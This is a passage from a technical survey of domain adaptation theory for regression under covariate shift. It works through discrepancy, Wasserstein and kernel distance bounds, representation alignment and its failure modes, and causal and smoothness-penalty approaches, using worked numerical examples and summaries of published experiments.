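source error = 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

target error = 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41

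The discrepancy is 0, yet the target error is more than four times the source error. This can happen because discrepancy measures only differences between constants, and no constant is close to f_0. The only term in the bound that reflects the problem is the joint error, which is 0.13 + 0.29 = 0.42, attained at the constant 0.3. Weighting by the density ratio would help, because the fit would then be 0.5, with a target error of 0.25.

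Allowing one free value per region removes the joint error but raises the discrepancy from 0 to 0.4. With unlimited source data, the fitted predictor would then have no error in either domain, while the bound would still be 0.4. Enlarging a class generally lowers the joint error and raises the discrepancy, but the analyst can measure only the change in discrepancy. The joint error is at least as large as the smallest source error in the class, so a poor fit in the source suggests a large joint error, but a good fit doesn't guarantee a small one.

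Either of the two general bounds can be tighter, depending on the case. For absolute loss in the same example, the best source constant is 0, with a source loss of 0.1. Every constant has a target loss of 0.5, so h_t can also be 0. The bound of Mansour and colleagues is then 0.5, which is exactly the target loss. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, because it also counts the source loss of 0.1 twice.

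Suppose that 51% of target patients are in the rare region. The best target constant becomes 1, although its target loss is 0.49, hardly better than the 0.51 for the constant 0. Because h_s and h_t are now 1 apart, the bound of Mansour and colleagues jumps to 0.49 + 1 = 1.49, which is more than the largest possible loss. The bound with the joint error is 0.71. It is more stable because it requires only one predictor that does reasonably well in both domains.

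### The cost of squared loss

Squared loss does not obey the triangle inequality, and the weaker inequality with a factor of 2 has to replace it in two steps of the proof. The result is

target error ≤ 2ℓ_Q(h_t, f_t) + 2 disc(P, Q) + 4ℓ_P(f, h_s) + 4ℓ_P(h_s, h_t)

For the constant 0.1 in the misspecified example, h_t is 0.5 and the bound is 0.5 + 0.64 = 1.14, which is useless for outcomes between 0 and 1. Using square roots instead gives a bound of (0.5 + 0.4)² = 0.81.

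For linear classes, the first factor of 2 is often unnecessary. If h_t is not on the boundary of the class, its residual h_t − f_t is uncorrelated over the target with any change of predictor within the class. The target error then splits exactly, as in Pythagoras' theorem:

E_Q[(f − f_t)²] = E_Q[(f − h_t)²] + E_Q[(h_t − f_t)²]

In the example this gives 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41. The discrepancy is zero and f equals h_s, so the later steps add nothing and the bound is exact. The analyst would still need target outcomes to compute the bound.

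### Discrepancy for linear predictors

For linear predictors, the discrepancy has a simple formula. Let H contain the functions xᵀw with ‖w‖ at most Λ. The difference between two of them is xᵀu with ‖u‖ at most 2Λ, and every such u occurs. With Σ_P = E_P[xxᵀ] and Σ_Q = E_Q[xxᵀ] as before,

disc(P, Q) = max over ‖u‖ ≤ 2Λ of |uᵀ(Σ_P − Σ_Q)u| = 4Λ² ‖Σ_P − Σ_Q‖

where the norm of the matrix is its spectral norm, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues.

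In the earlier example with two inputs, Σ_P = diag(1, 0.01) and Σ_Q = diag(1, 1), so the discrepancy is 3.96 for Λ = 1. If the second coefficient is off by 0.3, the target error is 0.09. Multiplying the source error by the eigenvalue ratio C = 100 gives exactly this value, while adding the discrepancy to the source error gives about 3.96.

If the second input is small in both domains, the additive bound can be tighter. With Σ_P = diag(1, 0.0001) and Σ_Q = diag(1, 0.01), C is still 100 but the discrepancy is 0.04. For a source error of 0.01, the additive bound is 0.05 and the multiplicative bound is 1. The additive form is far more common in the literature. In the survey by Redko and colleagues, only three of the 24 entries in the summary table multiply the source error.

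The discrepancy of linear predictors is zero when the source and target inputs have equal second moments, even if their distributions are very different. In one experiment by Mansour and colleagues, the source inputs are normal around (√2, √2) and the target inputs around (−√2, −√2), both with covariance 2I, and f_0(x) = (1 − |x_1|) + (1 − |x_2|) in both domains. The means differ only in sign, so the second-moment matrix Σ is the same in both domains, and the discrepancy is zero for linear predictors without an intercept. Yet the best such predictor has a coefficient of about −0.53 on each input in the source domain and +0.53 in the target domain. If the class includes an intercept, the discrepancy also depends on the means and rises to 16Λ².

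### Estimating the discrepancy

The analyst can compute the discrepancy between the two samples of inputs, P̂ and Q̂, in place of P and Q. For linear predictors, this requires two matrices of average products and an eigenvalue. The computation is harder for classification, because maximising over pairs of classifiers is closely related to finding the best classifier when none is perfect.

Mansour and colleagues bound the sampling error. For squared loss and predictions between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

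disc(P, Q) ≤ disc(P̂, Q̂) + 16(Rad_n + Rad_{n_Q}) + 3√(ln(4/δ)/2n) + 3√(ln(4/δ)/2n_Q)

where the complexities are those of H on the two samples, with the factor of 1/n in their definition. At δ = 0.05 and 10,000 inputs from each domain, the last two terms add up to 0.09. This is cautious for small classes. In the two-region example with one value per region, the sample discrepancy is the difference between two observed shares of rare patients, and its standard error is only 0.006.

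With many inputs, sampling error can be a serious problem. Suppose there are 100 independent standard normal inputs, and the analyst draws two samples of 10,000 from the same distribution. The true discrepancy is zero, but the spectral norm of the difference between the sample matrices is typically about 0.28, which gives a sample discrepancy of about 1.1Λ². This is more than the variance of the predictions from the largest linear predictor in the class, which is Λ².

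### Bounds for kernel methods

In *Domain Adaptation and Sample Bias Correction Theory and Algorithm for Regression*, Cortes and Mohri (2013) study the discrepancy for kernel classes, which contain the functions with norm at most Λ in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. If the kernel is universal, as the Gaussian kernel is, functions in its space can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed set of inputs. They prove that for squared loss and a universal kernel, the discrepancy is zero only if P = Q.

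In the proof, differences between functions in the class fill a ball of radius 2Λ. If the discrepancy is zero, E_P[g²] = E_Q[g²] for every g in that ball. Multiplying g by a constant extends this equality to the whole space, and approximation extends it to all continuous functions. Every nonnegative continuous function is the square of another continuous function, so P and Q give it the same average. Because P and Q agree on all these averages, they are identical.

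A second result compares the predictors that the same algorithm would learn from the source and target samples. Let f minimise the average loss on the source sample plus λ‖f‖_H², and let f′ minimise the same objective on the target sample with the missing outcomes filled in. Cortes and Mohri assume that outcomes have no noise. In the simplest case, f_s and f_t are equal, and the class contains them as well as f and f′.

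Strong convexity enters here through the penalty and not through the loss, which only has to be convex. The penalty has curvature 2λ in the kernel norm, so moving a distance D = ‖f − f′‖_H away from a minimiser raises the objective by at least λD². Apply this once to the source objective at f′ and once to the target objective at f, then add the inequalities. The penalties cancel, and

2λD² ≤ [ℓ_Q̂(f, f_0) − ℓ_P̂(f, f_0)] − [ℓ_Q̂(f′, f_0) − ℓ_P̂(f′, f_0)] ≤ 2 disc(P̂, Q̂)

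so D is at most √(disc(P̂, Q̂)/λ). If K(x, x) never exceeds r², the predictions of f and f′ differ by at most rD at any input.

In the general case, the bound includes a label-mismatch coefficient, η. This is the minimum, over predictors g in the class, of the largest |f_t − g| on the target sample plus the largest |f_s − g| on the source sample. If the loss changes by at most c per unit change in the prediction or outcome, then for every input x and outcome y

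|ℓ(f′(x), y) − ℓ(f(x), y)| ≤ c r √((disc(P̂, Q̂) + cη)/λ)

Like the joint error, η can be large without any change in the mean function. In the misspecified example with constants, the best constant leaves a largest difference of 0.5 in each domain, so η = 1. Because η uses the largest difference on each sample, a single unusual patient can determine its value.

For kernel ridge regression, Cortes and Mohri replace η with a finer coefficient, which depends on averages and vanishes when the two samples are identical. Under covariate shift it also vanishes for a Gaussian kernel if Λ is large enough, because the class can then match f_0 at every input in the two samples. If squared errors never exceed M, the bound becomes

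|(f′(x) − y)² − (f(x) − y)²| ≤ 2r √(M disc(P̂, Q̂)/λ)

This guarantee is weak unless the discrepancy is tiny. With r = M = 1 and λ = 0.015, about the value in one of the paper's experiments, the right-hand side is below 0.1 only if the discrepancy is less than 0.00004. The class also has to contain both trained predictors, whose norms can be as large as 1/√λ when outcomes lie between 0 and 1. A smaller λ can therefore require a larger Λ, which increases the discrepancy in proportion to Λ².

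In the same case, the root mean squared target errors of f and f′ differ by at most r√(disc(P̂, Q̂)/λ). The published theorem states this bound for the square of the difference, but its proof gives the bound for the difference itself.

### Choosing weights to minimise the discrepancy

Since the discrepancy is the only shift term in these bounds that an analyst can change, Mansour and colleagues proposed weighting the source examples to make it as small as possible. For linear predictors and squared loss, the weights z_i are nonnegative, sum to 1 and minimise

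‖(1/n_Q) Σ x̃_j x̃_jᵀ − Σ z_i x_i x_iᵀ‖

where the x̃_j are the target inputs. The analyst then trains on the weighted source data as usual. Finding the weights is a semidefinite program: minimise t subject to the condition that all eigenvalues of the matrix difference lie between −t and t. Problems of this kind are convex, so a solver can find the global minimum. Cortes and Mohri show that the version for kernels has the same form and needs only the similarities between inputs.

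The weights depend on the class. In the two-region example with one free value per region, the solution gives each region half the total weight, as the density ratio does. If the class contains only constant functions, every choice of weights gives a discrepancy of zero, so the method provides no reason to prefer one. Weighting also cannot create overlap between the source and target inputs. In classification, if two classifiers in the class disagree throughout a region that contains target inputs but no source inputs, and agree everywhere else, the discrepancy is at least that region's share of the target sample, whatever the weights.

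General-purpose solvers were slow for the kernel version, and the one that Cortes and Mohri tried failed above 750 points. They instead used gradient steps to minimise a smooth approximation to the largest eigenvalue. With 2,000 points, 20 steps took about half an hour on a single processor.

They tested the method on product reviews from four categories, predicting ratings from the 5,000 most frequent words and word pairs. The table gives root mean squared errors for each target category, averaged over the three possible source categories, with 1,000 unlabelled target reviews.

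| Target category | Unweighted source | Minimum-discrepancy weights | Trained on target outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.439 | 0.419 | 0.273 |
| DVDs | 0.430 | 0.335 | 0.252 |
| Electronics | 0.460 | 0.355 | 0.246 |
| Kitchen | 0.353 | 0.341 | 0.315 |

Weighting reduced the error in all 12 pairs of categories, and on average closed about 39% of the gap between training on the source and training on the target. But the experiment favoured the method in two ways. Each source sample combined 500 reviews from the source category with 200 labelled reviews from the target category, so some of the gain may come from giving those 200 more weight. Also, the outcomes were the predictions of a kernel regression fitted to the original star ratings, rather than the ratings themselves, which ensured that f_t was in the class.

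Cortes and Mohri also compared the method with two ways of estimating density-ratio weights, kernel mean matching and Sugiyama and colleagues' direct estimator, KLIEP. They used eight standard regression datasets and created covariate shift by accepting source examples with a probability that depended on one input. They ran ten trials per dataset, each with 200 source examples, 200 unlabelled target inputs and 1,000 test examples. Minimum-discrepancy weights gave significantly lower errors than kernel mean matching on several datasets and similar errors on the rest. KLIEP did about as well as no weighting. A second experiment, which oversampled examples that were easy to predict, gave similar results.

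### Generalised discrepancy

Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy*, argue that minimising the discrepancy is too conservative because the discrepancy is a maximum over all pairs of predictors, including ones that the learning algorithm would never choose. Their alternative lets the weights depend on the predictor under consideration. It appeared in a journal in 2019 as *Adaptation Based on Generalized Discrepancy*.

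The method starts with a set G of plausible mean functions, for instance all predictors in the class whose weighted squared error on the source outcomes is at most some limit. For each candidate f, the weights are chosen so that the weighted source loss is as close as possible to the target loss of f, whichever member of G is the truth. The best compromise is halfway between the largest and smallest of these target losses, so the algorithm minimises

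λ‖f‖_H² + ½ max over g in G of ℓ_Q̂(f, g) + ½ min over g in G of ℓ_Q̂(f, g)

The source outcomes now enter only through G. Cortes and colleagues prove that, for a suitable G, the resulting bound on ‖f − f′‖_H is never worse than the bound for fixed minimum-discrepancy weights. The suitable G depends on how well the class fits the unknown f_t, so they chose the size of G using 10 labelled target examples in a robot-arm task and 50 in the review and image tasks. The competing methods all received the same examples. The new method did at least as well as fixed weights throughout, but these experiments do not test it without target labels.

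Their synthetic example also shows a defect of fixed weights. Source inputs are uniform between 0.2 and 1, target inputs are uniform between 0 and 0.25, and the outcome is −x + x³ plus noise with standard deviation 0.1. The analyst fits a line through the origin. With unlimited data, the best slope is −0.40 in the source and −0.96 in the target.

For this class, minimising the discrepancy means matching the weighted source average of x² to the target average. The target average is about 0.02, but x² is at least 0.04 at every source input, so the closest match puts all the weight on the smallest source input. Before any shrinkage, the fitted slope is right on average, but it depends on one noisy outcome and has a standard deviation of about 0.5. Nothing in the objective prevents such extreme weights.

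### Choosing which target points to label

Guo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Transport Weights*, add a term for this variance. In their setting, the analyst can also buy the outcomes of a few target points and has to decide which ones. They assume covariate shift in the classical sense, with the same distribution of outcomes at each input. For a loss between 0 and 1 and weights w_i that depend only on the inputs, the predictor with the smallest weighted training error satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

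excess target risk ≤ disc′ + C √(Σ w_i²) (√k + √ln(2/δ))

where k is the pseudo-dimension of the class of losses and C is a universal constant. The factor √(Σ w_i²) is 1/√n for equal weights and 1 if a single point has all the weight.

Unlike the usual discrepancy, the distance disc′ measures loss against actual outcomes, so it accounts for misspecification. It is the most that the difference in expected loss between two predictors can change between the weighted training inputs and the target. For the constants in the two-region example, disc′ is 0.8 before any reweighting, while the ordinary discrepancy is 0. A bound that uses disc′ needs no joint error, but the analyst cannot compute disc′ from inputs alone.

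Guo and colleagues derive their bound by assuming that the expected loss of each predictor changes gradually with the input. Each target input's share of the weight is divided among labelled points, with a penalty proportional to their distance from it. The algorithm minimises the total penalty plus λ Σ w_i², where w_i is the total weight on labelled point i. It collects outcomes one at a time, choosing the target point that most reduces this objective. They prove that the total reduction is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible with the same number of outcomes.

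Their main tests were on image classification. With photographs as the target domain and 50 labels from a pool of 52,252 images, accuracy was 14 to 20 percentage points higher than with source data alone. With 100 labels, the method reached 72.9% when the source was paintings, compared with 68.8% for the best alternative, but it did slightly worse than the best alternative when the source was sketches (63.1% against 64.6%). The only regression tests used synthetic data, which combined a spread-out cluster of noiseless outcomes with dense clusters of noisy ones. The method used more of its labels on the noisy clusters than a competing method designed only to cover the inputs.

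## Bounds for smooth predictors and for learned representations

The discrepancy depends on which pairs of predictors the class contains. Another approach assumes that expected outcomes and the model's predictions both change gradually with the inputs. A model that is accurate for source patients must then be fairly accurate for similar target patients, even if no source patient has exactly the same record. The shift term in these bounds is the distance between the source and target inputs.

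### The Wasserstein distance

Think of P as a pile of earth that we have to reshape into Q. A transport plan specifies how much to move from each source input to each target input. Mathematically, it is a pair of random inputs (X, X̃), where X has distribution P and X̃ has distribution Q. The Wasserstein distance W_2 is the root mean squared distance moved under the cheapest plan:

W_2(P, Q) = min over plans of √E‖X − X̃‖²

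W_1 uses the mean distance instead and is never larger than W_2. If the target is the source moved by a fixed vector, both equal the length of that vector.

A function is Λ-Lipschitz if it changes by at most Λ per unit of distance between inputs. Assume covariate shift, and suppose that f and f_0 are both Λ-Lipschitz. Their difference g = f − f_0 changes by at most 2Λ per unit, so for each pair in the cheapest plan

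|g(X̃)| ≤ |g(X)| + 2Λ‖X − X̃‖

Root mean squares obey the triangle inequality, so taking them on both sides gives

√target error ≤ √source error + 2Λ W_2(P, Q)

If Λ = 1, the root source error is 0.1 and the target is the source shifted by 0.1, then the root target error is at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The bound holds with equality if all source patients have the same input and, between that input and the target's, f rises and f_0 falls as steeply as allowed. If the source and target mean functions, f_s and f_t, differ, the same argument works with f_s in place of f_0, and the term √E_Q[(f_s − f_t)²] is added to the right-hand side.

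The proof does not require the source and target distributions to overlap. If every source patient had an even age and every target patient an odd one, the total variation distance between the distributions would be 1, and no reweighting of the source could reproduce the target. Yet changing each age by one year might be enough to turn one distribution into the other.

When the domains overlap, the bound can be much worse than one based on the density ratio. Suppose the regions in the two-region example are points one unit apart. The optimal transport plan moves 40% of patients from the common region to the rare one, so W_2 is √0.4 = 0.63. With Λ = 1, the bound on the target error is (0.114 + 1.265)² = 1.9, compared with 0.065 from the largest density ratio.

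Published versions often use W_1 and add it to the risk itself. Chen and Xia multiply the distance between inputs by the Lipschitz constants of the predictor and the loss, then add a term for the differences in outcome between paired inputs. Their bound does not assume a smooth mean function, but the added term can be positive even under pure covariate shift because the paired inputs differ.

The additive form is also looser for small errors. When outcomes and predictions lie between 0 and 1, the squared loss changes by at most 2 per unit change in either. In the example with a shift of 0.1, if there is no noise and f_0 has slope 1, the additive bound is 0.01 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.41. The root form gives 0.3² = 0.09, because it reflects how little squared loss changes near zero.

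Shen and colleagues published another version, for absolute loss, in 2018. It requires only the predictors to be Lipschitz and accounts for the mean function through the joint error. *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks* (2025) applies this version to networks that take sets as inputs.

### Steep functions and many inputs

The bound is useful only if Λ × W_2 is small. With Λ = 10 instead of 1, the bound on the root target error in the example rises from 0.3 to 2.1, which is useless for outcomes between 0 and 1. Neural networks can be steep. For example, three layers that each stretch distances by up to a factor of 5 allow Λ = 125. An analyst can limit the predictor's steepness during training, for instance with a smoothness penalty, but has to assume a limit for f_0.

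Having many inputs makes the distance larger and harder to estimate. If each of 100 inputs moves by 0.1, the whole record moves by √100 × 0.1 = 1. For two samples of size n from the same distribution with d inputs, where d is at least 3, the sample W_1 is typically of order n^(−1/d), although the true distance is zero. With n = 10,000 and d = 10, n^(−1/d) is about 0.4, ignoring constants.

*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), an earlier version of Chen and Xia's work, compares estimated distances with true ones for normal distributions with 70 inputs and variance 1. Even the nearest of 10,000 points in a second sample is usually more than 8 units away, so the ordinary sample distance is above 8 even when there is no shift. The sample distance is on average at least as large as the true one, so the error is conservative, but the resulting bound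 is almost uninformative.

### Kernel distances

Kernel-based distances are easier to estimate. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares average similarities within and between the domains:

MMD² = E[K(X, X′)] + E[K(X̃, X̃′)] − 2E[K(X, X̃)]

where X and X′ are independent source inputs and X̃ and X̃′ are independent target inputs. It is also the largest difference between the source and target averages of any function with kernel norm at most 1. If the squared difference (f − f_0)² lies in the kernel's space, then

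target error ≤ source error + ‖(f − f_0)²‖_H × MMD

For a bounded kernel, the sampling error of the MMD is of order 1/√n + 1/√n_Q, regardless of the number of inputs. The difficulty is instead the norm, which depends on the unknown f_0 and can be very large.

*A Theory of Random Graph Shift in Truncated-Spectrum vRKHS* (2026) proves a bound of the same form with a Wasserstein distance between kernel features in place of the MMD. That distance is never smaller than the MMD, so the MMD bound is at least as tight for the same norm. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) restates a related theorem from 2017, which assumes a loss of the form |a − b|^p that is convex and obeys the triangle inequality. Convexity requires p ≥ 1 and the triangle inequality requires p ≤ 1, so the theorem covers absolute loss but not squared loss.

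All of these distances except W_2 are integral probability metrics, the family that Zhang, Zhang and Ye (2013) use in *Generalization Bounds for Domain Adaptation*. Each is the largest difference between a function's source average and its target average, over all functions in some set. The set of functions between 0 and 1 gives total variation, the set of 1-Lipschitz functions gives W_1, and the set of losses between two predictors gives the discrepancy.

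### Learning features with matching distributions

An analyst can't change P or Q but can change how the model represents the inputs. Representation alignment learns a feature map φ under which source and target look alike. The model predicts h(φ(x)), and training minimises

source training error + α × distance between the source and target features

where α sets how much alignment matters. The distance may be an MMD or a Wasserstein distance. Domain-adversarial neural networks, which Ganin and colleagues introduced, instead train a second network to tell source features from target features, while the feature map learns to make this difficult.

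The usual justification applies a discrepancy bound to the features. For absolute loss,

target error ≤ source error + discrepancy between feature distributions + joint error for predictors that use φ

Training reduces the first two terms, but the third can grow undetected, as Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) show in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*. Restricting the class to predictors that use φ can only lower the discrepancy and can only raise the joint error.

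Covariate shift may also hold for the inputs but not for the features. The expected outcome given φ(X) = z is an average of f_0 over all inputs with feature z, and the mix of those inputs can differ between domains. In the earlier example of a misspecified class, f_0 is 0 in the common region and 1 in the rare one. If φ maps both regions to the same feature value, the expected outcome given that value is 0.1 in the source and 0.5 in the target.

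### Perfect alignment with a large target error

Suppose the source inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the target inputs are uniform on [1, 2]. Both domains have the same tent-shaped mean function, f_0(x) = 1 − |x − 1|, which equals x on the source interval and 2 − x on the target interval, so this is covariate shift. The feature z is the distance from the left end of each interval, so z = x in the source and z = x − 1 in the target.

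The feature is uniform on [0, 1] in both domains, so every distance between the feature distributions is zero. Predicting z gives zero source error. In the target, however, the true mean is 2 − x = 1 − z, so

target error = E[(z − (1 − z))²] = E[(2z − 1)²] = 1/3

Predicting the constant 1/2 would give an error of only E[(1/2 − z)²] = 1/12. The joint error explains the failure. The tent function has zero error in both domains, but among functions of z, the constant 1/2 has the smallest joint error, 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6.

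The distance from the point 1 is another feature that is uniform on [0, 1] in both domains, and predicting 1 minus this distance gives zero error in both. The training objective is zero for either feature, so it can't be used to identify the right one, however much source data and unlabelled target data are available. Requiring the feature to be continuous would help here, because only the bad feature jumps from 1 to 0 where the intervals meet.

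The example adapts one for classification from *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019). In the original example, the source and target errors of every classifier that uses the aligned feature sum to 1, so a lower source error means a higher target error.

### When the outcomes are distributed differently

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound for yes-no outcomes. Let d_Y be the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure between 0 and 1, between the source and target distributions of outcomes, and let d_Z be the same distance between the distributions of features. If d_Y is at least d_Z, then for any predictor that uses the features

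source error + target error ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

The proof uses two facts. The source and target distributions of predictions are no further apart than those of the features, and in each domain the distance between the distributions of predictions and outcomes is at most the square root of the error. So if the distributions of outcomes differ a lot between source and target but those of the features hardly differ, the error must be substantial in at least one domain.

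Suppose that 10% of source patients and 50% of target patients are readmitted. With perfectly aligned features, the lower bound on the sum of the source and target errors is 0.07. A simpler argument gives a lower bound of 0.4. The model predicts readmission for the same share of patients at both hospitals, and its error at each is at least the gap between that share and the hospital's true readmission rate. The true rates differ by 0.4, so the two gaps sum to at least 0.4.

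The same reasoning works for regression. Aligned features give the same average prediction in both domains, and a root mean squared error is at least as large as the error in the average. Therefore

√source error + √target error ≥ |average outcome in the source − average outcome in the target|

If average stays in the source and target data are 5 and 7 days, a perfectly aligned model with no source error has a root target error of at least 2 days. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) studies the conflict between accuracy and invariance for classification and regression.

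These lower bounds reveal only one kind of failure. In the tent example, outcomes are uniform on [0, 1] in both domains, so the lower bounds are zero. Zhao and colleagues note that their bound is also zero in their own example.

They also trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer between three datasets of handwritten digits and street numbers, which have different digit frequencies. Target accuracy rose for the first ten or so iterations and then gradually declined, while source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory, but the lower bound applies only to the sum of the source and target errors, so it doesn't by itself imply that further training must raise the target error.

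### Information loss and overlap

Johansson and colleagues separate the unobservable part of the problem from the rest. For a loss of at most M, under covariate shift, their bound has the form

target risk ≤ weighted source risk + M × support gap + information loss

The first term weights source patients by the density ratio of the features wherever the source density is above a chosen threshold. The support gap is the extra probability in the target of feature values whose source density is below the threshold. The analyst can estimate both. The information loss is the target risk minus what that risk would be if target patients had the same distribution of outcomes as source patients with the same features. In the tent example, the first two terms are zero and the information loss is 1/3.

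This term vanishes if φ is invertible, so that we can recover each input from its features. Johansson and colleagues therefore suggest penalising features from which the input is hard to reconstruct. But if the source and target inputs don't overlap, an invertible φ can't make their features overlap. To create overlap, φ has to map some source inputs and some target inputs to the same features, and the analyst has to assume that those inputs have similar expected outcomes.

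If the domains already overlap, alignment may be unnecessary and harmful. For example, f_0 might be 0 in one region and 1 in the other, with the data split 90–10 between the regions in the source and 50–50 in the target. A feature that depends only on the region can then match the two distributions only by merging the regions. After merging, the predictor must be a constant, and the constant that fits the source best has a target error of 0.41. Ordinary training on the source, without alignment, would find f_0.

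Johansson and colleagues observed a similar effect with images of digits. They removed some digits from the target but kept every digit in the source, so source-only training should have worked well. The more digits they removed, the worse the domain-adversarial network did. When they kept its features and refitted only the predictor on target labels, accuracy was nearly as high as with full training on the target. The features still contained the necessary information, but the predictor learned from the source mapped them to the wrong labels.

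Alignment has had successes that overlap can't explain. Johansson and colleagues cite results on a benchmark where the source is plain digits and the target is digits on coloured photographs. Accuracy is above 55% when training on the source alone, above 80% when unlabelled target images are added, and over 95% when training on target labels. The source contains no colour images, so a useful shared representation must exist for this task.

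### Conditional alignment and methods for regression

One response to the lower bounds is to match the distribution of features separately for each outcome. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) does this for classification and calls ordinary alignment "fundamentally flawed" when outcome distributions differ. If the features of patients with a given outcome have the same distribution in both domains, so does the model's loss for that outcome, and its average is the same. The target risk is then at most the source risk times the largest ratio of target to source outcome densities.

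A continuous outcome has infinitely many values to match. In *COD*, Yang, Ren and Luo (2024) treat the whole family of conditional distributions as one object in a kernel space and compare its means and covariances across domains. They also prove that under exact conditional alignment, the source and target errors sum to at most twice the largest probability, over all outcomes, that the prediction differs from the outcome. A prediction almost never equals a continuous outcome exactly, so that probability is usually 1. The theorem therefore gives little support for regression, and the density-ratio argument above is more informative.

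Conditional alignment also requires target outcomes, which an unsupervised method has to replace with predictions. In the tent example, patients with a true outcome of 0.2 have feature 0.2 in the source and 0.8 in the target, but patients with a predicted outcome of 0.2 have feature 0.2 in both, so using predictions hides the mismatch. *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (2025) estimates the number of objects in images and uses predicted densities to separate foreground from background. It acknowledges that even ideal conditional alignment does not guarantee a lower target error. The joint error within each condition must also stay small.

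Other methods address a problem specific to regression. According to Yang and colleagues, representation subspace distance (RSD) is based on the finding that regression networks are sensitive to the scale of their features and that direct alignment can distort this scale. RSD therefore aligns the directions in which features vary and leaves their scale unchanged.

A later method, DARE-GRAM, starts from the least-squares formula (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀy, where Z is the matrix of features. The inverse matrix can be computed without outcomes, so the method can align it across domains, but computing Zᵀy requires outcomes. In the tent example the inverse matrices match exactly, but the average of zy is 1/3 in the source and 1/6 in the target. *WhiteCon* (2026) makes the related criticism that MMD alignment matches features without ensuring consistent regression outputs.

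### When alignment works

A sufficient condition is that both the features and the outcomes given the features have the same distribution in the two domains. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) assumes this and proves an error rate for a classifier trained on aligned features. With m labelled source examples, d features and smoothness β, the rate is m^(−β/(2β+d)), so it depends on d and not on the number p of original inputs.

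The rate requires at least m^(2(β+p+d+2)/(2β+d)) unlabelled examples. For p = 100, d = 10, β = 1 and only 100 labelled examples, this is more than 10³⁷, ignoring constants. Unlabelled data also can't show whether the assumption about outcomes holds, and it fails in the tent example.

Causal models give more concrete conditions. Chen and Bühlmann (2020), in *Domain adaptation under structural causal models*, analyse regression with squared loss and linear relationships. Their simplest alignment method fits a linear model to the source data while requiring its average prediction to be the same in both domains. They work out three examples with three inputs and unlimited data, in which the domains differ by shifts in averages. The table gives the target risks.

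| Setting | Source only | Aligned | Best linear predictor for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs cause the outcome | 0.200 | 16.333 | 0.200 |
| Outcome causes the inputs, same outcome distribution | 2.600 | 0.086 | 0.040 |
| Outcome causes the inputs, outcome distribution also shifts | 0.200 | 4.066 | 0.040 |

In the first setting, the average outcome differs by 4 between the domains. The constraint prevents the average prediction from changing by the same amount, which adds 4² = 16 to the risk. Training on the source data alone already finds the right function.

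In the second setting, each input is a multiple of the outcome plus noise plus a shift that depends on the domain. A disease that produces symptoms has this structure if the equipment in each domain adds a different constant to the measurements. The constraint selects combinations of inputs in which the shifts cancel. Those combinations have the same relationship to the outcome in both domains, so the aligned model's risk is 0.086 in the source as well. The mean outcome given all the inputs does change between domains here, so alignment can correct some changes that reweighting can't.

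Even in this favourable setting, the target risk depends on which features are aligned. Aligning the absolute values of the inputs gave a source risk of 0.044, lower than the 0.086 from aligning the inputs themselves, but a target risk of 0.667. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023) warns more generally that alignment can select "label-flipping" features, whose relationship to the outcome reverses in the target, as it does in the tent example. For the third setting, Chen and Bühlmann propose using several labelled sources to find a combination of inputs whose relationship to the outcome is stable. Their method uses this combination as a proxy for the outcome and aligns only what the proxy doesn't explain.

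Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, explain why the causal direction matters. If the inputs cause the outcome, unlabelled target inputs show how common each kind of patient is but provide no new information about the outcome given the inputs. If the outcome causes the inputs, a change in how it does so alters both the distribution of inputs and the mean function, so the unlabelled inputs provide evidence about the change.

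In one of their examples, the domains again differ by a shift in averages. The aligned model has coefficients (47, 59, 71)/272, and the best target model has (68, 68, 68)/272. They differ along a single direction, which the analyst can compute from source and target inputs alone, but finding how far to move along it requires target outcomes. More generally, Ha and Chen show that if the shift affects r of d directions and there are enough source and unlabelled data, learning the correction from n_t labelled target patients leaves an excess risk of order r/n_t, up to logarithmic factors. Training on those patients alone would leave an excess risk of order d/n_t.

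## Extending predictions to the target with a smoothness penalty

A smoothness penalty discourages the model from giving different predictions to similar patients at the two hospitals. Unlike representation alignment, which changes the features so that source and target look alike, it leaves the inputs as they are. If the expected outcomes of similar patients are also close, a model that is accurate in the source should be fairly accurate in the target. Mukherjee and colleagues prove bounds of this kind under covariate shift. Their penalties come from research on individual fairness, the principle that a model should treat similar people similarly.

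### The training objective

Let K(x, x̃) be a nonnegative number that measures how similar a source input x is to a target input x̃. For source predictions f and target predictions g, the penalty is

R(f, g) = E[K(X, X̃) (f(X) − g(X̃))²]

where X is drawn from P and X̃ independently from Q. A model that uses the same function in both domains has the penalty R(f, f), and training minimises

average source loss + λR(f, f)

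The first term needs source outcomes, and the second needs only inputs from the two domains. (The main text of the paper puts a factor of ½ in front of R. The constants below are for the version without it.)

The analyst has to supply K, which means judging which differences matter. If a model predicts occupations from biographies, for example, K could be large for two biographies that differ only in names and pronouns. *Post-processing for Individual Fairness* (Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to obtain such similarities. One is to compute exp(−θd²) from a distance d that ignores sensitive attributes, and set the similarity to zero when d exceeds a threshold. The other is to ask people which pairs the model should treat alike.

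### The extrapolation map

Suppose the source predictions f are fixed. The extrapolation map M assigns to them the target predictions g with the smallest penalty R(f, g). Write a(x̃) = E_P[K(X, x̃)] for the average similarity of a target input to the source. Setting the derivative of the penalty to zero at each target input gives

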